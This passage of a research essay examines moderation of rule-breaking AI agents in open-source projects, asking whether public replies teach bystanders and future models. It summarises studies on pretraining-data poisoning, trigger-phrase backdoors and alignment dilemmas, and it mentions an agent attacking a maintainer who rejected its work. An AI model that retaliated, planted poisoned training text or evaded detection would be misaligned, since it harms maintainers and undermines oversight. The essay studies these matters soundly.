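Most research on public explanations follows the people whose posts moderators removed. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation were less likely to have a later post removed. Explanations from human moderators worked no better than those from bots. A companion survey, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), found that users who had received an explanation or read the guidelines were more likely to consider the removal fair.

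A study of about 10,000 Reddit users, summarised by UF Warrington College of Business, also links removals to fewer later violations, particularly when users received explanations. But people who break a rule once might improve without a removal. In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) accounted for this by studying users of the debating forum ChangeMyView who kept commenting after breaking a rule but before the comment was removed. Removal reduced violations immediately afterwards, but the researchers found no evidence that it improved users' behaviour in other ways.

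*Who, Why, and How* (2026) examines 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. It warns that earlier research does not show whether users who get explanations accept the norm or learn to get around it, since either would lower the number of removals.

The 2019 study found that human explanations worked no better than bots', which is more favorable to standard replies than the simulation results were. But that result concerns offenders, who need only learn what they did wrong. A fellow member who wants to know whether people still care about the rule may learn less from a bot's reply.

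### What bystanders did

In *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023) studied how public explanations affect people other than their targets. They found 257 explanations on r/AskReddit and 379 on r/science from June 2022, and treated everyone else who commented in those threads as a bystander. They matched 4,842 bystanders on r/AskReddit and 4,890 on r/science with much larger groups of similar users who hadn't commented in any thread with an explanation, and compared how the groups' behaviour changed from the six months before to the six months after.

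Bystanders posted significantly more than the matched users in both communities. The share of their posts that were comments rather than new threads rose by about 19 percentage points more on r/AskReddit and 22 on r/science. The rate at which moderators removed their posts didn't change. In the 2019 study, by contrast, offenders posted less but had fewer removals.

The way the researchers chose the groups may partly explain the rise in activity. Bystanders had, by definition, commented in June 2022, while matched users needed only to have posted in the previous six months. The researchers then assigned each matched user a random comparison date. Some matched users had probably stopped posting by then, which would make the bystanders look more active even if the explanations had no effect.

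The finding on removals is inconclusive for a different reason. It is based on new threads, and the r/science data included only 2,453 of them, against 175,007 comments, so most bystanders there must have started few threads or none that moderators could remove. Jhaver and colleagues also suggest that bystanders might learn the rule they saw enforced but keep breaking others, which an overall removal rate wouldn't reveal. The study therefore doesn't support the claim that explaining one person's violation makes onlookers follow the rules, though it also doesn't show that bystanders learn nothing.

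Twitch, a live video site with chatrooms, provides evidence over a much shorter period. In *Shaping Pro and Anti-Social Behavior on Twitch Through Moderation and Example-Setting*, Seering, Kraut and Dabbish (2017) collected about 21 million chat messages during early March 2016. They examined how the ten messages after a given message varied with its content and with whether a moderator banned its sender. They defined spam as messages with many capital letters, symbols or Twitch's small icons. Their estimates for an average channel, adjusted for the amount of earlier spam and the speed of posting, are as follows.

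| Message just posted | Spam in the next ten messages |
|---|---|
| Not spam | 13.7% |
| Spam, sender not banned | 20.1% |
| Spam, sender banned | 15.5% |

People imitated spam, posting more of it after they saw it. A ban removed almost three-quarters of that increase but didn't bring spam below the level that followed an ordinary message. Seering and colleagues suggest that the banned message, though visible only briefly, still reminded people that spamming was possible.

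It isn't clear that the ban worked by deterring anyone. The broadcaster's video, which the researchers didn't record, could have affected what people typed. Banning someone on Twitch also removes their message from the screen, and most bans came within a second, probably from bots, so people had little time to read the message and copy it. On GitHub or a Wikipedia talk page, the violation usually remains visible beside the reply. A community that wants to discourage imitation might do better to hide the offending text and leave the explanation up.

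The effects faded fast. The correlation between the amount of spam in one block of ten messages and the amount in the next was 0.29, but it fell to 0.15 when 50 messages separated the two blocks. One ban is unlikely to change a channel's culture, although repeated bans might.

Seering and colleagues also found that people copied moderators most. Spam from a moderator raised later spam by 67.8%, compared with 38.6% for spam from a regular user. If this carries over to other communities, an administrator who insults an agent in public sets an example for people who will later argue with a human. One of the Wikipedia editors who questioned TomWikiAssist called it a "clanker", and readers of that page may have noticed the tone as much as the rule.

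### Codes of conduct in open source

Open-source projects have written thousands of codes of conduct, but researchers have mostly studied what the codes contain and how people discuss them. *Code of Conduct in Open Source Projects* (Tourani, Adams and Serebrenik, 2017) analysed the texts, drew on interviews with practitioners, and found that hundreds to thousands of projects had adopted the most popular codes, which had much in common. This shows that the codes spread, but a project can adopt one by copying a file.

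*Code of Conduct Conversations in Open Source Software Projects on GitHub* (Li, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2021) examines a sample of GitHub discussions that mentioned a code of conduct. Few members usually took part when a project first added a code, but a controversial decision to enforce it could draw a large and angry response. This fits the idea that people pay more attention to enforcement than to a written code, but it also shows that they may end up disagreeing with the enforcer.

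Neither study measured whether contributors behaved better after their project adopted a code. A before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret, because a project may adopt a code in response to a dispute that would have died down anyway. Randomising when and where contributors see the rules, as Matias did, would avoid this problem. For now, maintainers who cite a code of conduct to an agent have good reason to think that bystanders will recognise it, but little evidence that citing it will change how bystanders behave.

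### When a warning advertises the offence

Visitors to the Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona used to take a great deal of fossilised wood in small pieces. A sign there said the losses came to 14 tons a year. Cialdini and colleagues suspected that such signs increased theft by telling visitors that many others were stealing. They tested this in *Managing Social Norms for Persuasive Impact* (2006) by scattering marked pieces of wood along the paths and changing the signs at the entrances.

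One sign said that many past visitors had removed wood and showed several people doing so. Another asked visitors not to take wood and showed a single thief with a red bar across the picture. Visitors stole 7.92% of the marked pieces when the sign stressed how common theft was, and 1.67% when it stressed disapproval. *Yes!*, a popular book that Cialdini later wrote with Noah Goldstein and Steve Martin, reports a theft rate of 2.92% for paths with no sign, which is lower than the rate with the sign about past thefts.

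When a community announces that agents are misbehaving everywhere, anyone who runs an unsupervised agent learns that many others do the same. A complaint about the month's fortieth machine-written pull request has the same effect.

The comparison with the park is limited because the visitors who read the sign were the same sort of people as the thieves it described. Matias notes that people learn norms mostly from groups they feel close to, and the Twitch data are consistent with this. Users with a paid site-wide badge, which gave them no standing in the channel, raised later spam by only 15%. A human contributor who reads that bots are flooding a project may not copy the bots. People who run agents are more likely to copy other operators, so saying "everyone is letting their agents post unchecked" is probably riskier than saying "bots are attacking us".

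Under the coordination model, publishing a count of enforcement actions is probably safer than publishing a count of violations. Members decide whether to help with enforcement partly by estimating how many others will help, and they can't estimate that from the number of violations alone. "Reviewers closed all forty of these within a day" still discloses that there were forty, but it draws attention to what the reviewers did. If a community has to publish the raw frequency of violations, for example to persuade GitHub to provide better tools, it can do so in a report to GitHub instead of on the page where people open pull requests.

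### When the rule-breaker is an agent

The rule-breakers in the field studies above were people. When an agent breaks a rule, most of the bystanders are still people, so there is some reason to expect similar effects. The effects should be most similar for what bystanders learn about each other. A maintainer who sees a colleague apply the contribution policy to an agent learns that the colleague is willing to enforce it, much as they would if a person had broken the rule.

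Bystanders may learn less about their own obligations when the rule-breaker is an AI agent than when it is a person. Someone who sees a moderator remove another person's joke can easily imagine having their own removed. But a contributor who pastes in unchecked code from a chatbot may read a reply to the agent MJ Rathbun and conclude that the rule applies only to autonomous bots. The reply would teach that contributor more if it stated the requirement that applies to both of them. Matplotlib required that a human who understood the change vouch for it.

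Some bystanders will also side with the agent, as about a quarter of the commenters Shambaugh saw did. This is compatible with the coordination model, in which B joins only if A's rule seems to protect B too. Someone who believes projects should judge code only on its quality doesn't see a ban on agents as protection. Watching the maintainers enforce the ban may show that person that the maintainers agree with one another, without making that person want to help.

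Other operators may use a public explanation to learn how to avoid detection. Jhaver and colleagues raise this possibility for human users, some of whom respond to moderation by disguising what they post. If editors explain that they recognised an agent by its phrasing or its invented page numbers, the next operator can tell an agent to avoid both. A community can say which rule the agent broke without revealing how anyone noticed.

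Some of the bystanders may be language models. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests how well models pick up a community's norms from its members' interactions. It uses 48 invented norms that are unlikely to appear in any training data, so a model that follows one must have learned it by watching.

A community could use Matias's method to test whether its public responses teach human bystanders. It would post an explanation on a random half of the threads where it caught an agent breaking a rule, without telling reviewers which half, and compare how often the human participants in each half later broke the same rule. Matias built his software, CivilServant, so that Reddit communities could run such experiments themselves. Few projects will have caught enough agents to get a clear answer alone, so several would probably have to pool their threads.

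## Do public responses shape future models?

When Shambaugh answered MJ Rathbun on GitHub, he hoped that future agents would read the reply too. He wrote politely that people and agents were still working out how to treat each other, and he offered the agent the same patience he hoped to receive. The reply could influence a later agent if it opened the page while working, or if a developer had trained its model on a copy of the page. Researchers have begun to measure the effect of training, and text about AI can clearly change a model. But most of their evidence comes from training on thousands or millions of documents, and none of it concerns a reply like Shambaugh's.

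### Opening a page and training on it

A model can retrieve a public reply by opening the page during a task, even on the day someone posts it. That page can matter a lot because it may be one of only a few texts in the model's context.

Training is slower, because months can pass before a company releases a model trained on newly collected text. Each page also has less influence, because it is one among billions. But any effect it does have reaches every agent that runs on the model.

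Shambaugh's hope is more plausible for agents that look up past responses than for models trained on them. An agent working on matplotlib has some reason to look at the project's closed pull requests, where it could learn that the maintainers want a human to vouch for new code.

Failed retrieval can also affect later readers. If Shambaugh is right, blocking AI tools from his blog led to the invented quotations in Ars Technica. The day before, he had wondered what another agent searching the internet would think of the affair. Other agents could then find the quotations, and crawlers could copy them. An archived copy of the article stayed online after Ars Technica withdrew it. AI tools can still write about a page's subject when they are blocked from the page, but they may have to use worse sources.

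The block doesn't stop an operator from passing the text to an agent by hand. Ember's operator apparently posted a comment under the same blog post in the name of Ember, an OpenClaw agent. The comment discusses the post in detail, mentions that Ember can edit its own persona file, and lists limits that Ember and its operator had chosen, including a requirement to ask before acting externally. Nobody can easily check who wrote it. If an agent did, it had connected the matplotlib case to its own set-up, which is roughly what a maintainer would want. But the limits were already in place, so they didn't result from the blog post.

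### From web page to training data

Before a model can learn from a reply, a crawler has to copy the page. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It supplies about 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection of training text. Site owners can keep crawlers out with a file of instructions, limits on traffic or legal terms. Once a page is copied, software extracts the plain text and discards menus and other clutter. Filters then screen the text for spam, language and quality. The developer pretrains a model on whatever is left, and post-training may later weaken or reverse what the model learned.

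Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text that outsiders add to web pages gets through these steps. Their method, HALFLIFE, simulates the process on stored copies of pages, using the extraction software and filters behind Dolma 3. They were concerned with deliberate manipulation of models, but the survival rates are also relevant to a maintainer's reply, since it too is text added to a page the writer doesn't own. Each percentage below is a share of the text that survived the previous stage.

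| Stage | Share that survived |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 71.9% |
| Rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| Language filter, keeping English | 40.4% |
| Quality filter | 47.1% |
| All four stages together | about 4% |

The paper's headline figure of 0.13% is much lower because it is the chance for any page in the crawl, and the researchers found comments on only 3.4% of pages. The 4% figure applies to a comment that is already online. The comments people had originally written on these pages passed the filters slightly more often than the researchers' test passages, which raises the estimate to about 5%. A page in English should also pass the language filter, and leaving that stage out gives about 10%, assuming English pages do no better or worse than others at the remaining stages.

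The filters keep or remove whole pages, so they can remove a thoughtful reply or keep an insult because of the text around it. This could be a particular problem for software projects, because a thread full of code and error logs might break the rule on the ratio of symbols to words, however clearly the maintainer wrote.

None of these figures comes from GitHub or Wikipedia's talk pages. About 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress, a system for running blogs and other websites. AI developers may collect GitHub discussions separately or leave them out. Graf and colleagues add that the major AI companies' crawlers may behave differently from Common Crawl's, and that they tested only one set of filters. The 4% is therefore a rough guide for ordinary blog comments and could be far off for pull requests.

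Common Crawl also misses anything that a page's scripts load, because it saves the page's code without running the scripts. Graf and colleagues found that advertisements are missing for this reason, and a discussion that loads the same way would be missing too.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In one test, about two-thirds of the claims meant to influence a model's beliefs kept their meaning after the rewrite. Rewriting might preserve a norm that a maintainer states but remove the maintainer's courtesy or sarcasm.

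Defences against manipulation could reduce the survival rate further. Graf and colleagues recommend that developers consider stripping comments from pages or filtering them separately, and that they give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. These are sensible precautions against people who plant text on purpose, but stripping comments would also remove honest moderators' replies. The recommendation about logins might affect GitHub less, since posting there requires an account.

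Developers whose crawlers respect the block on Shambaugh's blog, or can't get past it, probably won't collect his posts. They might still collect his reply on GitHub. If MJ Rathbun's blog has no such block, a future model could be trained on the agent's attack but not on Shambaugh's blog, which has the fullest answer to it.

### What models learn from accounts of AI behaviour

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a large amount of text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI reaches a model. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) from scratch, starting with 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general web text. Before any post-training, the models went through "midtraining" on another 50 billion tokens, mostly of higher quality.

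The researchers compared four models. The baseline trained on ordinary text. For the second, they removed documents that mentioned AI or wicked machines, about 9% of the web text. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus documents written by other models, which made up about 1% of the tokens. One model's added documents described AI systems misbehaving, and the other's described AI systems behaving well when the stakes were high.

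The researchers then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with two possible answers. In one, an AI is designing its successor and must decide whether to make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The bad answer always offered the AI some advantage, such as more resources or protection from being shut down. Some dilemmas came from articles and had matching synthetic documents. Others came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents about these. The table shows how often each model chose the bad answer. When testing the models after post-training, the researchers also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

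| Training text | Article dilemmas | Held-out dilemmas | Article dilemmas after post-training | Held-out dilemmas after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misconduct added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good conduct added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Adding accounts of good conduct had by far the largest effect, which extended to the held-out dilemmas and lasted through post-training. Adding these accounts worked better than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues point out that the added documents often show an AI considering the harmful option and then rejecting it, whereas the model trained on filtered data had seen almost nothing about such situations.

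The smaller differences are harder to interpret. A model that guesses will choose the bad answer half the time, so the 45% and 51% in the first column are both close to guessing. The baseline model was also the most inclined to choose an answer by its position in the list. The researchers reversed the order of the answers to balance this out, but a model that chooses by position still scores nearer 50%. The difference between the baseline and the filtered model may therefore partly reflect how much the question itself affected each model's answers. The effect of good conduct is too large to explain this way.

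The form of the text also mattered. Tice and colleagues tried stories, including public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and dependable AI companion. These had much less effect than documents that directly described what an AI did and why. The researchers suggest that too much of the novels' text was plot and scenery, or that the other documents were more similar to the test. An incident thread may have the same weakness as the novels, since the one sentence stating the norm can be surrounded by code, jokes and argument.

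The models only had to choose between two written answers, which is much easier than following a rule they run into halfway through a task. They were also too weak to work as agents, and their post-training was simpler than what leading companies use. The study shows that text about AI can shape a model's choices, but not how large the effect would be in a current agent on GitHub.

### Does publicising misconduct make later models worse?

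The results for the model trained on AI misconduct throughout give little support to the worry that writing about misconduct teaches it to later models. Before post-training, the model did slightly worse than the baseline on the article dilemmas and the same on the held-out ones. After post-training, it did clearly better, choosing the bad answer 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline.

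Tice and colleagues' possible explanation is that a model trained on a lot of bad behaviour may represent it more distinctly, which would make it easier for post-training to suppress. They haven't shown that this is what happened. They also couldn't explain why the model had already started to improve during midtraining, while it was still being trained on text about misconduct.

The result also depends on when the model saw the text. In other runs, the researchers added accounts of misconduct only towards the end of training. A model that saw them during midtraining chose the bad answer 67% of the time before post-training and 42% after it. A model that saw them only in the last billion tokens chose it 74% of the time before post-training and 43% after it. Even after post-training, both models chose the bad answer more often than the baseline did.

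Text about misconduct made up half of that last billion tokens, which is unlikely to happen by accident. The midtraining result is more worrying because the share there was only about 1%. Still, developers usually choose late training text with some care, and old incident threads scattered through a web crawl are more like the condition in which misconduct text appeared throughout training. A developer that deliberately added recent incident reports near the end of training would have more reason to worry.

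Other evidence from the same study supports the worry. Removing ordinary discussion of AI from the training data improved the model, and some of the improvement remained after post-training. It is odd that removing such text and adding more text about misconduct should both help. Each condition used only one full training run, so chance may account for some of the pattern. For now, the possible effect on future models isn't a good enough reason for a community to hide an incident, and the results are too inconsistent to promise that publishing one will help future models.

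### What models learn about people

Incident threads also describe people, and an agent's behaviour may depend on what its model has learned about them. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) studied this by further training copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of synthetic articles, reports and forum threads. The sets covered the same tasks and settings but gave the users of AI assistants different main motives. Users mostly wanted to help others in the prosocial set and to exploit them in the antisocial set. In the other two sets, they advanced their own interests fairly or just got a task done.

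The researchers tested trust with a game. The model started with $10 and chose how much to send to another player. The amount tripled on the way, and the other player could return some of it. In one version, the model first saw a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the other player had returned little. The antisocial model then sent a person 8 cents on average, while the prosocial model sent about $4.30. The antisocial model had become less trusting of people in particular, since it sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return.

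When the other player had no record, the antisocial Qwen model sent less than the prosocial one, but both sent more than the original. The researchers repeated the work with another model, OLMo, whose antisocial version sent a stranger $1.10, compared with $2.30 from the original and $3.40 from the prosocial version. In both model families, the text about exploitative users led to less trust than the text about helpful users, but trust fell below the original model's level only in OLMo.

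The antisocial model was also suspicious in ordinary work, reading bad intentions into 78% of harmless requests, against at most 2% for the other models. It gave more help with malicious requests than the original model did, so its suspicion didn't make it safer. In a simulated fishery, where five agents had to leave enough fish for the stock to recover, one antisocial agent among four ordinary ones caused the stock to collapse in all 15 runs. When a prosocial agent took its place, 14 of the 15 runs lasted the full year.

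Kumar and colleagues also trained a model on the accounts of AI misconduct that Tice and colleagues had released. This model rarely came to believe that users were exploitative, and it behaved differently. Training on text about misfortunes that were nobody's fault didn't produce the suspicion either. The antisocial model had apparently learned something specific about people's motives, not just a gloomy tone.

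Nobody has tested whether hostile exchanges with agents have a similar effect, so any answer is an inference. The nearest match to the antisocial documents is probably a statement about the people behind the agents, such as "they run these bots to exploit volunteers", because it also attributes a bad motive to people who use AI. Calling an agent a "clanker" makes no claim about its operator's motives. A model that saw enough insults might still learn to expect hostility from people, but that would be a different effect from the one in the experiment.

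There are several reasons to doubt that a few angry threads would do this. The antisocial documents presented exploitation as an established finding about most users, while a thread usually shows a few people arguing about one case. Many threads also contain patient explanations. Kumar and colleagues gave their documents to a finished model in concentrated form, and did not follow them with the full post-training that normally comes after pretraining.

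They do raise the possibility of a cycle, in which accounts of how people and models treated each other become training data for the next models. Denials might not interrupt it. Kumar and colleagues cite research finding that models can adopt a claim even when the documents mark it as false. This is one reason they stated everything in their own documents affirmatively. A maintainer who repeats an agent's accusation to rebut it could therefore give a later model another copy of the accusation, though no study here has tested this on public disputes.

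### How many replies would it take?

Most communities post far less text than these experiments used. One per cent of 500 billion tokens is 5 billion tokens, equivalent to 6.25 million public replies of 800 tokens (roughly 600 words) each. The synthetic documents in the study by Tice and colleagues were of similar length, averaging a little over 700 tokens, but most replies that close a pull request are much shorter.

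For the required 6.25 million replies to reach the model, people would need to post between 120 and 160 million if 4% to 5% survive crawling and filtering. At the higher 10% rate for pages in English, they would still need to post more than 60 million.

The total could be higher for larger models. If the effect depends on the replies' share of the training text, a model that trains on 10 trillion tokens would need 100 billion tokens of replies, or 125 million surviving replies. If it depends on the number of documents, about 6 million would be enough for a model of any size. Tice and colleagues leave open which one matters.

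A given amount of text seems to have more effect near the end of training. Adding accounts of good conduct only during midtraining used a tenth of the synthetic text, equivalent to 625,000 replies, and bad answers still fell to 14% after post-training, compared with 34% for the baseline. But developers decide what goes into midtraining, so a community can't get its replies included by posting them in public, though developers could choose to include collections of good replies.

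A small model can change after far less text if it trains on that text alone. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), training on about 3,000 documents made an existing model with 8 billion parameters much more considerate of animals. It scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the first model trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens. Its advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. A value that fades this quickly might not last through a company's post-training.

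Graf and colleagues mixed even smaller amounts of text into ordinary pretraining data to make models prefer one of two rival companies. For their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the added text made up one token in every 100,000. The model chose the favoured company 63.7% of the time, up from 52.5%. After it was trained to follow instructions, the figure was 53.6%, against 51.3% for a model that had never seen the added text. With only 60 test comparisons, that 2.3-point gap could easily be chance.

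### Why 250 documents can be enough

A well-known result seems to contradict these large numbers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents could plant a hidden behaviour in a model, making it produce gibberish when a certain trigger phrase appeared. This worked in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents.

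The experiment isn't evidence that 250 good replies could teach every future model to behave better, because the planted behaviour was tied to a phrase that would hardly appear anywhere else. Every document containing the phrase had the same pattern, and nothing in the billions of other tokens contradicted it. This is probably why extra clean text made so little difference.

Responding to a refusal is much more common, and the web already contains an enormous number of examples of people accepting rejection, arguing with it, apologising and taking revenge. A few hundred replies would have to influence the model despite all these examples, including in projects and disputes that the replies never mention.

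The attack also counted as a success only if the model behaved normally when the phrase was absent, so the 250 documents were meant to leave its general behaviour unchanged, and they did. Souly and colleagues tested only narrow behaviours, and note that more complex ones might need more data. They didn't check whether the effect would survive realistic post-training. In a related test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened it.

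The next table puts the amounts side by side, with each one converted into replies of 800 tokens.

| Study | Text added, in tokens | Equivalent in replies | What changed | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, throughout training | 5.5 billion | 6.9 million | Choices in a wide range of dilemmas | Large effect remained |
| Tice and colleagues, midtraining only | 500 million | 625,000 | The same | Large effect remained |
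| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 5.1 million | 6,400 | Concern for animals | Advantage disappeared |
| Graf and colleagues, smallest amount | 520,000 | 650 | Preference between two companies | Little or nothing remained |
| Souly and colleagues | 420,000 | 525 | Response to one trigger phrase | Weakened slowly with clean text; realistic post-training not tested |

These studies used different models and measured different things, so the table can't show exactly how much text a given change needs. But the effects that needed only a few hundred replies' worth of text were narrow, and the only broad effect shown to last through post-training needed hundreds of thousands of replies' worth or more.

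A few hundred pages might still teach a later model specific facts, such as that MJ Rathbun was an agent that attacked a maintainer, or that matplotlib requires a human to vouch for code. Names like these are rare enough that little other text would outweigh those pages. This knowledge would be useful, but an agent can know a project's rule and break it anyway.

### Testing norm statements directly

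No study cited here has trained a model on public replies that state a norm and then checked whether the model follows that norm when acting as an agent. The documents about good conduct are similar to such replies, but they describe what an AI did, whereas a maintainer's reply usually tells an AI what it should have done.

The nearest test is *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote a list of principles for a model and had another model use them to comment on about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Half of the commented text was harmful. Each comment responded to the passage before it and cited principles where they applied, much like a maintainer's reply to a violation with a link to the rule. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added about 0.55% to the training text.

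Models that saw the comments from the start of pretraining followed the principles better and made better choices in unfamiliar dilemmas. Adding the comments only at the end helped models resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers, but did little to improve their values. This is hard to reconcile with Tice and colleagues' success with late text. The two teams used different documents and tests, though, so each result could hold for its own setup.

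The comments also had an advantage over a maintainer's reply because they were written in the first person, as the assistant, and each followed a special marker that later introduced the assistant's own answers. The benefits shrank when post-training didn't connect the assistant to that voice. A human maintainer writes as somebody else, so a model might learn from such replies how maintainers talk without learning that an agent should do what they ask.

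Researchers could adapt Minder and colleagues' method to test whether public responses shape future models. They would write several thousand fictional incidents in which an agent breaks a project's rule, then train copies of one model on different versions of them.

| What follows the violation | What the version would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The effect of reading about misconduct alone |
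| A short reply giving the rule and the reason | The effect of stating the norm |
| A hostile reply giving the same rule | The effect of tone |
| The short reply, after which the agent withdraws its work | The effect of seeing an agent comply |
| The short reply, after which the agent attacks the maintainer | The effect of seeing an agent retaliate |

Another copy would train on ordinary project discussions of the same length, to measure the effect of the extra text alone. All the copies would then need the same post-training, including practice working as agents, because later training removed most of the effect in the smaller studies.

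The test should use projects and rules that did not appear in any of the incidents. Each model would work on a task, come across a rule against AI contributions and decide what to do. The researchers would record whether it stopped, asked its operator, carried on or became hostile to the maintainer. They would need far more than the 30 runs per agent in RepoComplianceBench's test of bans. Even zero refusals in 300 runs would be compatible with a true refusal rate as high as about 1.2%.

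Researchers could avoid the cost of a full training run by starting from existing models. Each full run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, but training one of their released models on another billion tokens would take roughly 40 hours at the same rate, before any post-training. Those models are too weak for agent tasks, so researchers could test them only on written dilemmas. For the agent tasks, researchers could further train a larger open model, as Kumar and colleagues did.

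If late training on norm statements changed the models' behaviour, that would show such replies can work at the tested dose. If it didn't, the question would stay open, because Minder and colleagues found that values changed only when the comments were present from the start of training. Someone would then have to pay for at least one full training run. It should include doses well below 1%, since volunteer communities are more likely to produce a few thousand surviving replies than 6 million.

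## Which lessons of commons governance still hold?

Somebody has to read the agents' work and then write the public replies, even if those replies never influence a future model. In a volunteer project, a few people do most of this. Matplotlib's meeting notes (2025) list three to eight people at each weekly maintainers' meeting from January to May 2025. When Matplotlib announced version 3.11.0, it credited 246 authors and 936 pull requests, presumably not counting the many pull requests that maintainers read and turned down.

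In 1990 the political scientist Elinor Ostrom proposed eight principles for managing something that many people use and anyone can overuse. She based the principles on communities that had managed forests, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations without ruining them. Ostrom assumed that the users were people. Some of her principles still work for AI agents because a community can apply them to the operator, but others need changing.

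### Reviewers' attention as a shared resource

A common-pool resource, such as a fishing ground, is hard to keep people away from, and whatever one person takes is no longer there for others. The attention of open-source reviewers fits this definition. Almost anyone with a GitHub account can open a pull request, and a reviewer who spends an hour on it can't spend that hour on another. The code itself is different, since a million people can run matplotlib without using any of it up. Reviewers' attention renews itself every week, as a fish stock does every season, but overuse can shrink the supply permanently if tired reviewers quit.

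The effort of writing code used to limit how much of it reviewers were asked to read. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes reviewers' attention as a scarce resource that contributors traditionally give their own work in return for. Tim Hoffmann, another matplotlib maintainer, wrote in a comment quoted in the blog post *agentic smack down* that "Agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code." The post explains that agents can produce unlimited code with little effort, while a small number of core developers still review it by hand.

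A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a merged change is worth *v* hours of work to the person submitting it, producing it takes *c* hours, and reviewers accept it with probability *p*. Submitting is worthwhile if

*p* × *v* > *c*,

so the lowest worthwhile chance of acceptance is *c*/*v*. If each review takes *r* hours, reviewers spend *r*/*p* hours for every change they merge. In this invented example, *v* is 10 hours and *r* is half an hour.

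| | Person writing the code | Operator using an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a change | 3 hours | 3 minutes |
| Lowest chance of acceptance worth trying | 30% | 0.5% |
| Review time per merged change at that chance | 1 hour 40 minutes | 100 hours |

Sending in a change with a 1% chance of acceptance is a sensible choice for an operator who doesn't have to review it, so the operator isn't necessarily malicious or even careless. Reviewers can reject a hopeless change in less than half an hour, but they would have to do it in 30 seconds to keep up with how much easier changes have become to produce.

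GitHub's *The cost of saying yes has changed* argues that AI reduces the work of producing a change but not the work of maintaining it. It advises teams to ask for a small, narrowly scoped attempt at a minor change before debating it, which moves some of the planning into review. This may suit a company that pays its reviewers, but in a volunteer project it would take up more of reviewers' time, which is already scarce.

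### Ostrom's principles and the evidence for them

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies relevant to Ostrom's principles, most of them about forests, irrigation or fisheries. For 77 cases, they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully and whether each principle was in place. They split three of the principles into two parts each. For each principle, the table leaves out cases without clear information on it.

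| Principle | Present in successful cases | Present in failed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Boundaries: it is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1. Boundaries: the limits of the resource are clear | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2. Fit: rules on use suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2. Fit: users benefit in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Participation: most people affected by the rules can help change them | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
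| 4. Monitoring: someone watches the resource and its users | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4. Monitoring: the monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions: penalties depend on the seriousness and context of the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Conflict resolution: users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. Recognition: outside authorities let users make their own rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
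| 8. Nesting: larger systems organise their governance in several layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every principle was more common in the successes than in the failures. The gap was especially wide for monitors who answer to the users and for benefits in proportion to effort, though both findings are based on few failed cases. Graduated sanctions have more modest support, appearing in 76% of successes and 37% of failures.

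These are correlations, and causation can run the other way. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 forest systems in India that found that forests with guards were in worse condition. The researchers concluded that villagers tend to hire guards once a forest is already in trouble.

Ostrom's theory is about "fallible, norm-adopting individuals who pursue contingent strategies in complex and uncertain environments". Such people make mistakes, adopt their group's norms and adjust their behaviour to what others do. Cox and colleagues read the principles as conditions under which these people can come to trust each other. An agent can't build trust over several years unless its files and account last that long. Its operator can, so for each principle it matters whether a community is dealing with the agent or the operator.

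### Boundaries

A community that sets boundaries needs to know who is inside them. Neighbours in a fishing village recognise each other, but an online community sees only accounts, and in AISI's July test later agents used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Operators are easier to define as members because a person can take responsibility for whatever an account does, but this depends on the operator coming forward.

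Most projects with written AI policies draw the boundary around a responsible person. Hora and colleagues found policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, or about 12%, and added 36 from well-known projects and organisations. Of these 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. But 67.3% require substantial human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code, 48.8% require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 43.4% hold the human contributor accountable. The rest don't mention accountability.

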